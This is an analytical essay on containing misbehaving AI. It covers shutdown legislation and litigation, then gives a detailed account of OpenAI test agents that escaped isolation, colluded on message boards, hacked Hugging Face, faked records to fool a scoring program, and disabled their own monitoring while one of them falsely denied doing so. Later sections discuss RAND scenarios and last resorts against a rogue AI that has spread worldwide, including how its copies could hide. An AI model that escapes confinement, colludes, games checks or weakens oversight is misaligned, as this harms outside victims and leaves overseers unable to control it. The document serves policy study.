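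The Kill Switch Act would be an improvement in some ways. The Secretary would have to report the reasons for an order to Congress, keep it proportionate and answer an appeal within five days, and the company could go to a federal court. But the bill defines an incident so broadly that a determined Secretary could probably find one at any large developer. For example, a programming agent that cheats to make its code pass a customer's tests is arguably pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. A narrower definition would help, as would a deadline for the court, which the bill doesn't set. Requiring a judge's approval before an order takes effect would be safer for companies but would make the order too slow to be useful in an emergency.

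### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Bonta alleges that the company ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments badly and misled the public about its safety practices. The state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigators (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

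The claims rest on two general legal rules: California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which deals with interference with rights that a whole community shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state is seeking court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, the return of improperly obtained money, any profits from the violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing.

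In its own account, published on 26 August, OpenAI had acknowledged that experimental models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own. It said that it was isolating its tests better and adding monitoring, and that the incident had not affected customer data or services. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five of its customers' datasets, so OpenAI's reassurance seems to cover only OpenAI's customers. OpenAI has conceded much of what happened, which leaves the court to decide whether the company should have prevented the incident and whether it deceived anyone.

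How much OpenAI could lose depends on how the court counts violations. Bonta says the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If the court instead found that the company had misled a million Californians and counted each person the same way, the total would be $5 billion.

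The court orders may matter more than the money because they could change how OpenAI runs its next experiments. But they will not come quickly. Bonta took four months after the attack to file the suit, and a case like this can take years.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Lawsuits can also prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them. This works for ordinary accidents, but the incentive is too weak when the damage would far exceed the company's value. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and a failure of its model would do $20 trillion of damage. A precaution that lowers the chance of failure by one percentage point is worth $200 billion to everyone affected. It is worth only $10 billion to the company, which can't lose more than it has. If the precaution costs $50 billion, shareholders who care only about money will refuse it.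 The economist Steven Shavell described this weakness in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Nobody could sue at all after a loss of control that killed everyone.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a company causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the risk it took. The company would then pay for near misses while it could still afford to. The Hugging Face attack seems to be the kind of case Weil has in mind. But Bonta's suit relies on fixed penalties and recovered profits, which depend on what OpenAI did and earned, not on how much worse the attack might have been. Weil's approach also requires a near miss to happen before the disaster, and a court to estimate a risk that experts disagree about.

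### What experts thought would work

For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), RAND asked 24 American specialists in AI and policy which legal measures would make a catastrophe less likely. The study used the Delphi method: the panel answered the same questions in three rounds and could revise its views between them. It rated 11 categories of measures for desirability and feasibility, and was not very hopeful about most of them. It considered voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising. Mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors came last. The panel also thought Congress and the president were unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

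This counts against a bill like Sanders and Casar's, but less than it appears to. A measure can score badly because the experts think it wouldn't work or because they think nobody will enact it, and they became more pessimistic about feasibility as the rounds went on. They answered in January and February 2025, more than a year before AI agents attacked Hugging Face and before the Commerce Department forced two models offline. A panel that met today might be less sure that strict measures are politically impossible and less confident in voluntary ones.

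### A six-week delay that gains two or three days

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller experiments would continue. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

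The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the six weeks. A single company can't gain much time for the world when others are close behind. If a competitor would have built a dangerous system three days after Anthropic, the world would gain at most three days, however long Anthropic waited.

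The delay may still be worthwhile because the extra weeks could make Anthropic's own model safer, which matters if it would otherwise have been the one to fail. But a voluntary delay restrains only the companies that choose it, and those are unlikely to be the most reckless. Casar argues that letting companies act on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

### Losing ground to foreign developers

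A law could hold back all American developers at once, so that none lost ground to another, but it would not bind Chinese developers. Casar acknowledges that some people in the technology industry oppose a compulsory pause without an international agreement, and President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

The objection is serious, because the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind in December. A year-long American pause would probably give up the lead. Chinese developers might take longer than three months to catch up, though, because part of their speed comes from distilling American models, and they would have no newer ones to copy during a pause. Sanders and Casar also want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls during the pause. Without an agreement, an indefinite pause would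 mostly change which country's developers took the risk first. A pause of a few months would lose much less ground, and companies could use the time as Anthropic says it will.

Shutdown powers hardly raise this problem. An order to switch off one misbehaving system leaves the company's other models and its competitors alone, and a country gains little from being ahead with a system it can't control.

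### Officials who know less than the company

Any regulator will know less about a model than the people who built it. A ban based on the number of computing operations needs little expertise, but it treats careful and careless developers alike. Rules that target careless developers need officials who can tell the difference, and a company can mislead officials who rely on its reports. One remedy is to make the company prove that its model is safe before it may proceed, as Sanders and Casar propose for advanced AI. An official who doubts the evidence can then refuse approval without having to show that the model is dangerous. However, a timid or badly staffed department would also block useful systems.

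According to Bonta, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 losses of control and told investigators of more than 80 only after the state began asking. Bonta also alleges that there were warning signs before July. If so, a regulator entitled to see incident reports as they came in could have asked about those signs before the agents reached Hugging Face.

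## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face had to stop OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running programs and using the results to decide what to do next. Hugging Face did not know at first whose agents they were. The incident is the best-documented real case of reactive containment.

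OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym. In the test, an agent has to break into a program through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden piece of text as proof. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it was already selling. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking to see the models' full ability. It relied on isolation to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. The isolation failed because the agents found flaws in the systems that were supposed to confine them.

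The fullest independent account comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third for the safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's detection of the attack and its response, so OpenAI is the only source for the dates of its alerts and decisions. They had far more material than they could read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of it. They acknowledge that the model might have misled them.

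### Ten weeks from the first message to disclosure

OpenAI's technical report gives most of the dates (times are UTC):

| Date | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message for other agents | – |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time an OpenAI team notices | 14 days |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff let the test continue | 32 days |
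| 5 July | A second alert leads staff to a compromised server, which they rebuild | 8 days |
| 7 July, about 21:00 | The runs behind the attack begin | 2 days |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents are back on the internet | 3 hours |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first extract data from Hugging Face's internal systems | 3 days |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts them out | About 2.5 days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by unidentified AI agents | 3 days |
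| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert starts OpenAI's investigation | 3 days |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the test | 5.5 hours |
| 20 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible | Under 31 hours; exact time unknown |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | About a day |

An agent left a stray file on a shared OpenAI server as early as 20 April, so the first unsanctioned act may have happened three weeks earlier than the table suggests.

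OpenAI's decisive alert came eight days after the agents got into Hugging Face and 54 days after they first reached the internet. In the five and a half hours after the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and credentials, and took control of one of OpenAI's own research machines.

An internal OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and getting online much earlier, in late May. On 27 June the staff on call traced an alert to ExploitGym, saw that agents were using a shared server as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July responders found that someone had gained administrator control of that server. They took it offline, fixed the flaws they knew about and rebuilt it, which erased the messages. But the managers in charge did not understand that agents had been cooperating, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

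OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the first message board existed, so erasing the messages could not remove what the model had learned. The agents soon found a new way to set up a message board.

OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this attack, so they should do well on it. The June alert also shows that detecting a problem is not enough to stop it. OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts may matter more. Staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, whereas in June the run continued unless someone made a case for stopping it.

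### What the agents were after

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 of them made contact on the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents had a good deal of organisation, but it was looser than the sprawling hierarchy described in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The busiest early coordinator issued only about a tenth of the assignments while it was active, and agents sometimes overwrote one another's work.

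Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group. Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the hacking. But they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got the answers, so they tried to find out how the program worked and hoped to learn this from Hugging Face's private data.

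Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scoring program. It was the main motive for about 60 percent of them, while about 30 percent mainly wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. These figures come from the AI analysis, and Wijk and colleagues say the two motives were often hard to separate. Stealing test solutions, the motive OpenAI (2026) gave in July, now looks like the lesser one. OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check how agents got their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

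Agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. A few refused to take part, but more than 90 percent of those already active on the board joined in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Wijk and colleagues found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Developers therefore can't count on agents to report each other.

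### Who ended the attack

Hugging Face removed the agents without OpenAI's help. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and its staff closed the flaws, cancelled the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. The exact time of detection is unknown. The agents did most of the damage over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the alert about this intrusion took longer.

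Hugging Face says it recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, in a reconstruction that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. It first tried to analyse the records with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the material because it looked like an attack. It then used GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, so published weights helped the defender in this case.

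Luck may have helped as well. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the AI analysis had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents ended these runs, but they don't know what. So activity had fallen well before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, although those agents still downloaded some of its source code on 13 July. They also gained permission to alter some code, but Hugging Face says it found no unauthorised change in anything it shipped, as Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

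The two companies then investigated the same attack separately. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, and after reading the announcement of 16 July it asked Hugging Face whether its data was affected. OpenAI dates this contact to 17 July, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates it to 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had saved and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them after the break-in, and this match revealed that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

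### Why the agents were still within reach

OpenAI could stop the agents by stopping programs on its own computers. By 20 July it had blocked anyone from starting ExploitGym again and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. The agents had also run commands on Hugging Face's servers and on a machine that someone had rented from the cloud company Modal, but the models directing this were still running at OpenAI. If the models had been running on rented machines, OpenAI would have needed help from every cloud company involved, just as Hugging Face had to ask Modal to shut the agents out of the machine rented there.

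The agents were not trying to survive, either. Some that lost access to Hugging Face assumed it was down for maintenance and waited. Others ran experiments that might help the other agents but risked crashing their own runs. The agents often looked for ways around automatic security checks but rarely thought about hiding from people. About 7 percent of the records that Wijk and colleagues studied contained small falsifications, apparently meant to fool the scoring program. Agents that wanted to keep running could have falsified records to mislead OpenAI's staff and used those five and a half hours on 19 July to set themselves up elsewhere.

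Even without such an aim, the agents left behind keys and code that were still usable after their runs ended. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found these and used them to regain administrator access. Ending a run stops an agent but does not remove what it has planted, so OpenAI had to rebuild the whole cluster.

OpenAI's list of what the agents took includes credentials, source code and private datasets, but no model weights. OpenAI could therefore put the research model out of use by stopping all work with it on 25 July and locking its weights away. But on 29 July, ten days after the alert that started its investigation, it found another version from the same family on its own systems and had to shut that down too. If the agents had sent a copy of the model elsewhere, locking up the original would have achieved little, and OpenAI would have faced the much harder problem of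 an AI that had spread beyond its developer.

It also helped that no customer was using the research model. OpenAI would have had a much stronger reason to keep it running if its main product had led the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on sale with its usual safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, adding the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses could reduce the tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold.

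### The Australian portal

On 18 June, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI model researching Australian healthcare costs got into restricted parts of a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI discovered this only in mid-August, while reviewing older tests because of the Hugging Face attack. It told the government on 10 September in an email to a public inbox, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian and TechCrunch. That was 84 days after the breach and nearly four weeks after OpenAI discovered it.

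The government was also slow. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, read the email on 11 September, informed the national cyber agency on the 15th and first asked OpenAI for details on the 22nd. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on the 24th, after the public had waited 98 days, and criticised OpenAI's response (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

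The Australian government and OpenAI still disagree about what the model did. Albanese says it wrote files to an internal government server, but OpenAI has not confirmed this in its account, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Neither has found evidence that the model reached anyone's personal records.

OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day or so of connecting its agents to the break-in, but took weeks to tell Australia. The company says it wanted to finish investigating first and should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. That may be the whole explanation, but Hugging Face might well have identified OpenAI by itself, since it had already announced an attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. Australia had noticed nothing, so a developer that wanted to keep quiet could have done so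 far more easily in that case.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents weakened its safety monitoring after taking routine instructions as permission. One agent then falsely denied it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

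These cases did far less visible harm than the break-in, but they weakened the monitoring that OpenAI now relies on to catch another one. When an agent weakens a monitor, the next alert may come late or not at all, whether the agent acted out of malice or eagerness to finish a job. It is unclear how long the monitoring was weaker before anyone noticed.

### How much depended on OpenAI

Hugging Face ended the attack on its own servers by acting alone. But it could not switch off the models, which spent the next six days attacking OpenAI's systems instead. Only OpenAI could switch them off, and it had a self-interested reason to, since its own cloud was under attack. A reckless developer would probably have done the same, but it might not have admitted responsibility, locked up a valuable model or given outsiders its records.

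Publicity made cooperation more likely. Fortune (2026) reported that in late July OpenAI was under significant pressure from security researchers, executives and the rest of the industry to share what it had learned. Outsiders have much less influence when they have no public incident to point to. Australian officials could have repaired their portal at any time, but didn't know it needed repair until OpenAI told them. Outsiders could neither notice nor fix the weakened monitoring.

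The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major developers, not just OpenAI. The proposal would have helped outsiders understand the July attack but would not have shortened it, because an investigation begins only after the company has noticed something and decided that it is serious, and OpenAI had not reached that point in May and June. To shorten the attack, an outside body would have needed access to the security alerts and someone willing to overrule the staff who wanted the test to continue.

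### Whether warning shots lead to prevention

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. The phrase expresses the hope that a frightening but limited accident will make people accept precautions they would otherwise reject.

Some evidence supports this. Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the bill to ban superintelligence followed two months later. California has sued OpenAI. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports a similar reaction in Australia, although the breach did little direct harm.

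But neither American bill has become law, and the attack wasn't the only reason for them. A bill that appears two days after an event was probably already in preparation. The American government had also forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, before anyone outside OpenAI had heard of the rogue agents. The attack seems to have drawn more attention to existing proposals.

Most of these responses would also help contain dangerous systems rather than prevent them. The Kill Switch Act and California's suit both deal with systems that have already misbehaved. Only the proposed ban would stop anyone from building a dangerous system, and it is the least likely to succeed. The focus on containment is understandable, because people who have just watched a shutdown come late want a faster one.

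The clearest case of a warning leading to prevention is inside OpenAI. After the attack, it paused part of the training of its latest models. In late August, some research was resuming, but its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold while it looked for more evidence that the models were safe. The pause was voluntary and OpenAI could end it at any time, but it delayed more capable systems before they were built, at what the company describes as significant cost.

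OpenAI had not reacted that way in May, on 27 June or on 5 July, although its staff had seen much of the same behaviour. One obvious difference is that by late July there was a victim outside the company and the whole industry was watching. If that changed OpenAI's mind, incidents that a developer can keep private will do little to make it take preventive action.

Future warnings may also be harder to see. The July agents left tens of thousands of readable messages on OpenAI's own server and made little effort to hide from people. A more capable system that tried to hide might give no warning until it was too late to stop it.

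## Fighting an AI that has already spread worldwide

OpenAI ended the July attack by stopping programs on its own computers. If its agents had copied their model onto machines in dozens of countries, neither OpenAI nor any single government could have stopped them. Anyone who would rather wait than act early needs to say how they would handle this case. Nobody has faced it yet, so the evidence comes from a crisis exercise, a technical study of last resorts and tests of how well AI can break into networks.

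### Robot Insurgency

RAND has rehearsed such a crisis with people playing the president's most senior security advisers. Predd and colleagues ran the exercise, called Robot Insurgency, four times over two months starting in spring 2025. It belongs to the same series as Two Moonshots, the exercise about a Chinese sprint for AGI. Each run took two hours and needed no preparation. The 50 participants included 17 current or former American officials, and the rest were analysts. The fourth group consisted entirely of officials, while the third had only one.

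The story begins with a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

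In every run, participants' choice of response depended on who was behind the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to head off a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. Against terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. Against a rogue AI, they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time, so wrongly blaming China for a rogue AI's attack could start a conflict with the country whose help it most needs, while the AI keeps spreading.

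Some measures made sense no matter who was to blame. Participants wanted to protect critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots. But they doubted that the government could order a general shutdown of robots, vehicles and industrial controls, or that it knew which ones to shut down first. Many of these machines come from abroad. Some participants suggested building off-switches into the hardware, since an infected machine might ignore a software command. Others worried that these switches could threaten security and civil rights. A switch that lets officials stop every car in a city would also be an attractive target for the AI.

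Once they knew they were facing an AI, all four groups wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and data networks they would need to organise anything. Two groups discussed what to tell the public, and couldn't agree on whether civilians should destroy machines that might be infected. Doing so might remove a threat or wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

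Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible after the agents had spread so far. Their view is weak evidence of how likely such a disaster is, because RAND wrote the scenario to be severe. Past cyberattacks have mostly had less effect than strategists expected. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that this was mainly because human experts were scarce, and that AI will ease the shortage.

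The exercise was too easy in one respect, because participants received confirmation of who the culprit was after a week. Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it because OpenAI came forward, but an AI that had escaped everyone's control would have no owner watching over it to come forward. It could also imitate Chinese hackers to set its opponents against each other.

### Nuclear explosions above the atmosphere's lower layers

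In the RAND report *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three last resorts that could in principle have a worldwide effect and that the United States could try quickly without waiting for other countries. Vermeer assumes that the AI has spread globally, or is about to, and is an imminent threat to humanity or to the survival of the American government. The report leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, although Vermeer thinks these would probably be better wherever responders knew what to target.

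The most drastic option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear weapon detonated far above the ground produces a burst of energy that induces high voltages in wires and circuits below. The field can reach about 50,000 volts per metre, so a conductor one centimetre long would pick up

$$50{,}000 \times 0.01 = 500 \text{ volts},$$

which could permanently damage the small components connected to it.

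How many of the AI's machines an electromagnetic pulse would destroy is very uncertain. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside tenfold, and concrete also gives some protection. Large data centres, which would be the main targets, may be among the better-shielded buildings. Setting off a real pulse is the only way to find out how equipment would fare.

The pulse is also strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres for each weapon. A bigger bomb doesn't help much, because the strength of the field levels off. In Vermeer's example, responders want to hit a tenth of the world's land, or about 15 million square kilometres, which would take 150 weapons. They would have to pause between detonations to let the atmosphere recover, and nobody knows for how long.

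A nuclear electromagnetic pulse might harm people more than the AI. Long power lines pick up far more energy than short wires, so the attack could cripple the grid that supplies homes and hospitals but leave the data centres working. An AI with shielded robots or backups elsewhere could also carry on. The attack would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, and they might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option.

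### Switching off the internet

A global internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and coordinating its existing copies. Vermeer considers three ways to carry out such a shutdown.

Responders could interfere with internet routing. The internet consists of about 200,000 separate networks, which exchange information about which addresses each can reach. If the largest carriers all withdrew this information at the same time, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of those carriers are probably outside the United States, so the US government would have to gain control of many foreign companies at once. A capable AI might also set up its own routes through smaller networks.

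A second approach is to disable the system that translates names such as "rand.org" into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries, which makes this the most manageable of the three approaches for the American government. However, other servers store copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly, so responders might end up blocking almost everyone except the AI.

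Finally, they could disable the exchange points and cables that carry internet traffic. More than 1,000 exchange points connect networks to one another, and companies have laid or planned more than 600 undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private links would still work, and Vermeer thinks it would be physically impossible to disconnect everything in time.

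Even a partial shutdown could slow the AI's spread, because large models take a long time to copy over slow connections. If the AI has three trillion weights, stored in one byte each, copying them takes 40 minutes over a fast connection of 10 gigabits per second, but four weeks over a slow satellite link of 10 megabits per second. Short messages between copies would still get through, so losing the fast cables would hinder the AI's spread much more than its coordination. A small model could still spread over slow links.

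Banks, emergency services, traffic control, factories and armed forces depend on the internet, so shutting it down for long would do enormous harm. It would also leave the AI running on every machine it had reached, and people would have to hunt for it without the internet. Vermeer judges that attacks on the internet's routing and domain name systems might be feasible for a while, but could at best contain the AI. A shutdown is worth the harm only if responders can use the time it gains to remove the AI some other way.

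### Sending AI after AI

That other way would probably involve AI. Vermeer considers two kinds of tool, one that deprives the rogue system of computing power and one that hunts it down.

Digital vermin, an idea that Vermeer credits to the RAND researcher Edward Geist, would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI and for everyone else using an infected machine. They would resemble malware that mines cryptocurrency on other people's computers, except that their calculations would be useless. They would have to adapt to new machines and survive the AI's attempts to delete them. Designers could include an off-switch for use after the crisis, but the AI might find it and turn the vermin off. Without an off-switch, people might have to live with the vermin afterwards.

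A hunter-killer AI would look for copies of the rogue system and remove them. Vermeer lists three things it must be able to do:

- break into computers and stay there;
- defeat an opponent that adapts and has considerable computing power of its own;
- remain under human control, or at least share human aims.

Vermeer suspects that the last two may be incompatible. If a hunter-killer has to wait for a person to approve every step, a rogue AI with no such restriction could outrun it. If the hunter-killer acts freely, its makers have released another powerful system that spreads by itself, and they may lose control of that one too.

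In August 2003 someone released a much cruder hunter-killer, a worm called Welchia. It broke into Windows computers, deleted another worm called Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch for the flaw that Blaster used, but it generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks itself. Welchia did roughly what its author seems to have intended, so the damage came from its spreading without permission. A well-aligned hunter-killer could do the same kind of harm.

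Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other two last resorts, but still highly speculative. The study suggests combining all three. Responders would send in the AI tools first, then restrict the internet to limit the rogue system's spread, and save the nuclear pulse for last. The order matters because the tools would travel over the same networks as the rogue system. Once the internet was down, they could work only on machines they had already reached.

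### What favours the defenders

The defenders' biggest advantage is probably computing power. A rogue AI would have to steal it from scattered machines, while a hunter-killer could have whole data centres. If ability depends on computing power, as Vermeer assumes, the extra power could make up for the restrictions people put on the hunter-killer. Large models also need specialised chips, and fairly few companies own most of those and could inspect their own machines. The defenders' advantage would shrink if useful models became small enough to run on ordinary devices.

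Defenders also have permission to be on most of the machines they need to search. An owner can hand over a password, reinstall the software or unplug the machine. A software company can send a repair to millions of users, and each repair they install before an outbreak closes off one way for a rogue AI to get in. AI is also speeding up repairs. In November 2026 Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the Linux project had repaired more than a thousand flaws in the core of its operating system in a month, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

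Cooperation would multiply these advantages. If one company found out how the AI hid its files, the others could search for the same trick the next day. Governments could share the names of infected data centres so that police could shut them down. But the rogue copies could also cooperate, as OpenAI's agents did in July, and they would not need to negotiate first.

### What favours the rogue AI

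A rogue AI can hide by doing nothing. An encrypted copy of its weights looks much like any other large file, and a copy that isn't running produces no suspicious traffic. Defenders have to find every copy, but the AI has to keep only one. Suppose there are 10,000 copies and each has a 99.99 percent chance of being found, independently of the others. (The figures are invented.) The chance of finding them all is

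$$(0.9999)^{10{,}000} \approx 37\%.$$

So even a search this thorough would probably miss something. In reality the chances would not be independent, because one overlooked hiding place could hold many copies.

Missing a copy isn't always fatal. Weights on a disk do nothing until someone or something runs them, and a copy that was started later would face defenders who knew what to look for. For a system of moderate ability, containment might resemble controlling an infectious disease, with occasional outbreaks and permanent surveillance. A single surviving copy of a superintelligence, however, might do irreversible harm before anyone noticed.

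The law and ordinary caution restrict defenders much more than they restrict a rogue AI. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers do. Defenders need to test their tools and get a hospital's consent before using them on its computers, because crashing those computers would harm patients, whereas an attacker that crashes them can try another hospital. In another country, defenders would need that government's consent as well. If an American program sent to destroy a rogue AI entered Chinese servers uninvited, China would have good reason to treat it as an attack, whatever Washington said its purpose was.

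Defenders also need AI that will do the work and stay loyal. The safeguards on commercial models hindered Hugging Face in July, but governments could arrange access to less restricted ones in advance. Loyalty is harder to arrange. Few of the OpenAI agents on the message board refused to join the July attack, although they ran on two different models. A hunter-killer that came across persuasive messages from the system it was hunting might change sides, especially if the same company had trained both similarly.

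### How AI models broke into a hardened test network

Vermeer assumed in 2025 that if a rogue AI had the hacking skills to spread worldwide, defenders could build a tool with similar skills. Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) have since made that assumption look realistic. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models have now completed the hardest.

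Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security. It took five months to build and secure, and the NCSC reviewed its design. Earlier networks had contained a weak path for the models to find, but AISI planted none in this one. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
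|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the model's median price, $1 million of computing would pay for almost 6,000 such break-ins. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in these tests.

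The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, so the results do not show what a customer could do with the public versions. This condition is realistic for a rogue AI, because nobody could count on its safeguards still working. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error also gave the models a head start and that no security team was watching.

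The lack of a security team matters most here. Fifteen hours is a long time for an intruder to go unnoticed, and an alert team, or an AI working for one, might have caught it and locked it out. The tests show how poorly a well-built network protects itself when nobody is guarding it, but not whether AI attackers would beat AI defenders.

These models still can't break some targets. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports testing the model on real software and hardware. It succeeded in 39 percent of the challenges rated hard, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but in none of those in the top category.

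Defences designed around today's models may not last long. AISI measures hacking ability by the length of the tasks models can complete reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and three months later it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have since exceeded even that trend.

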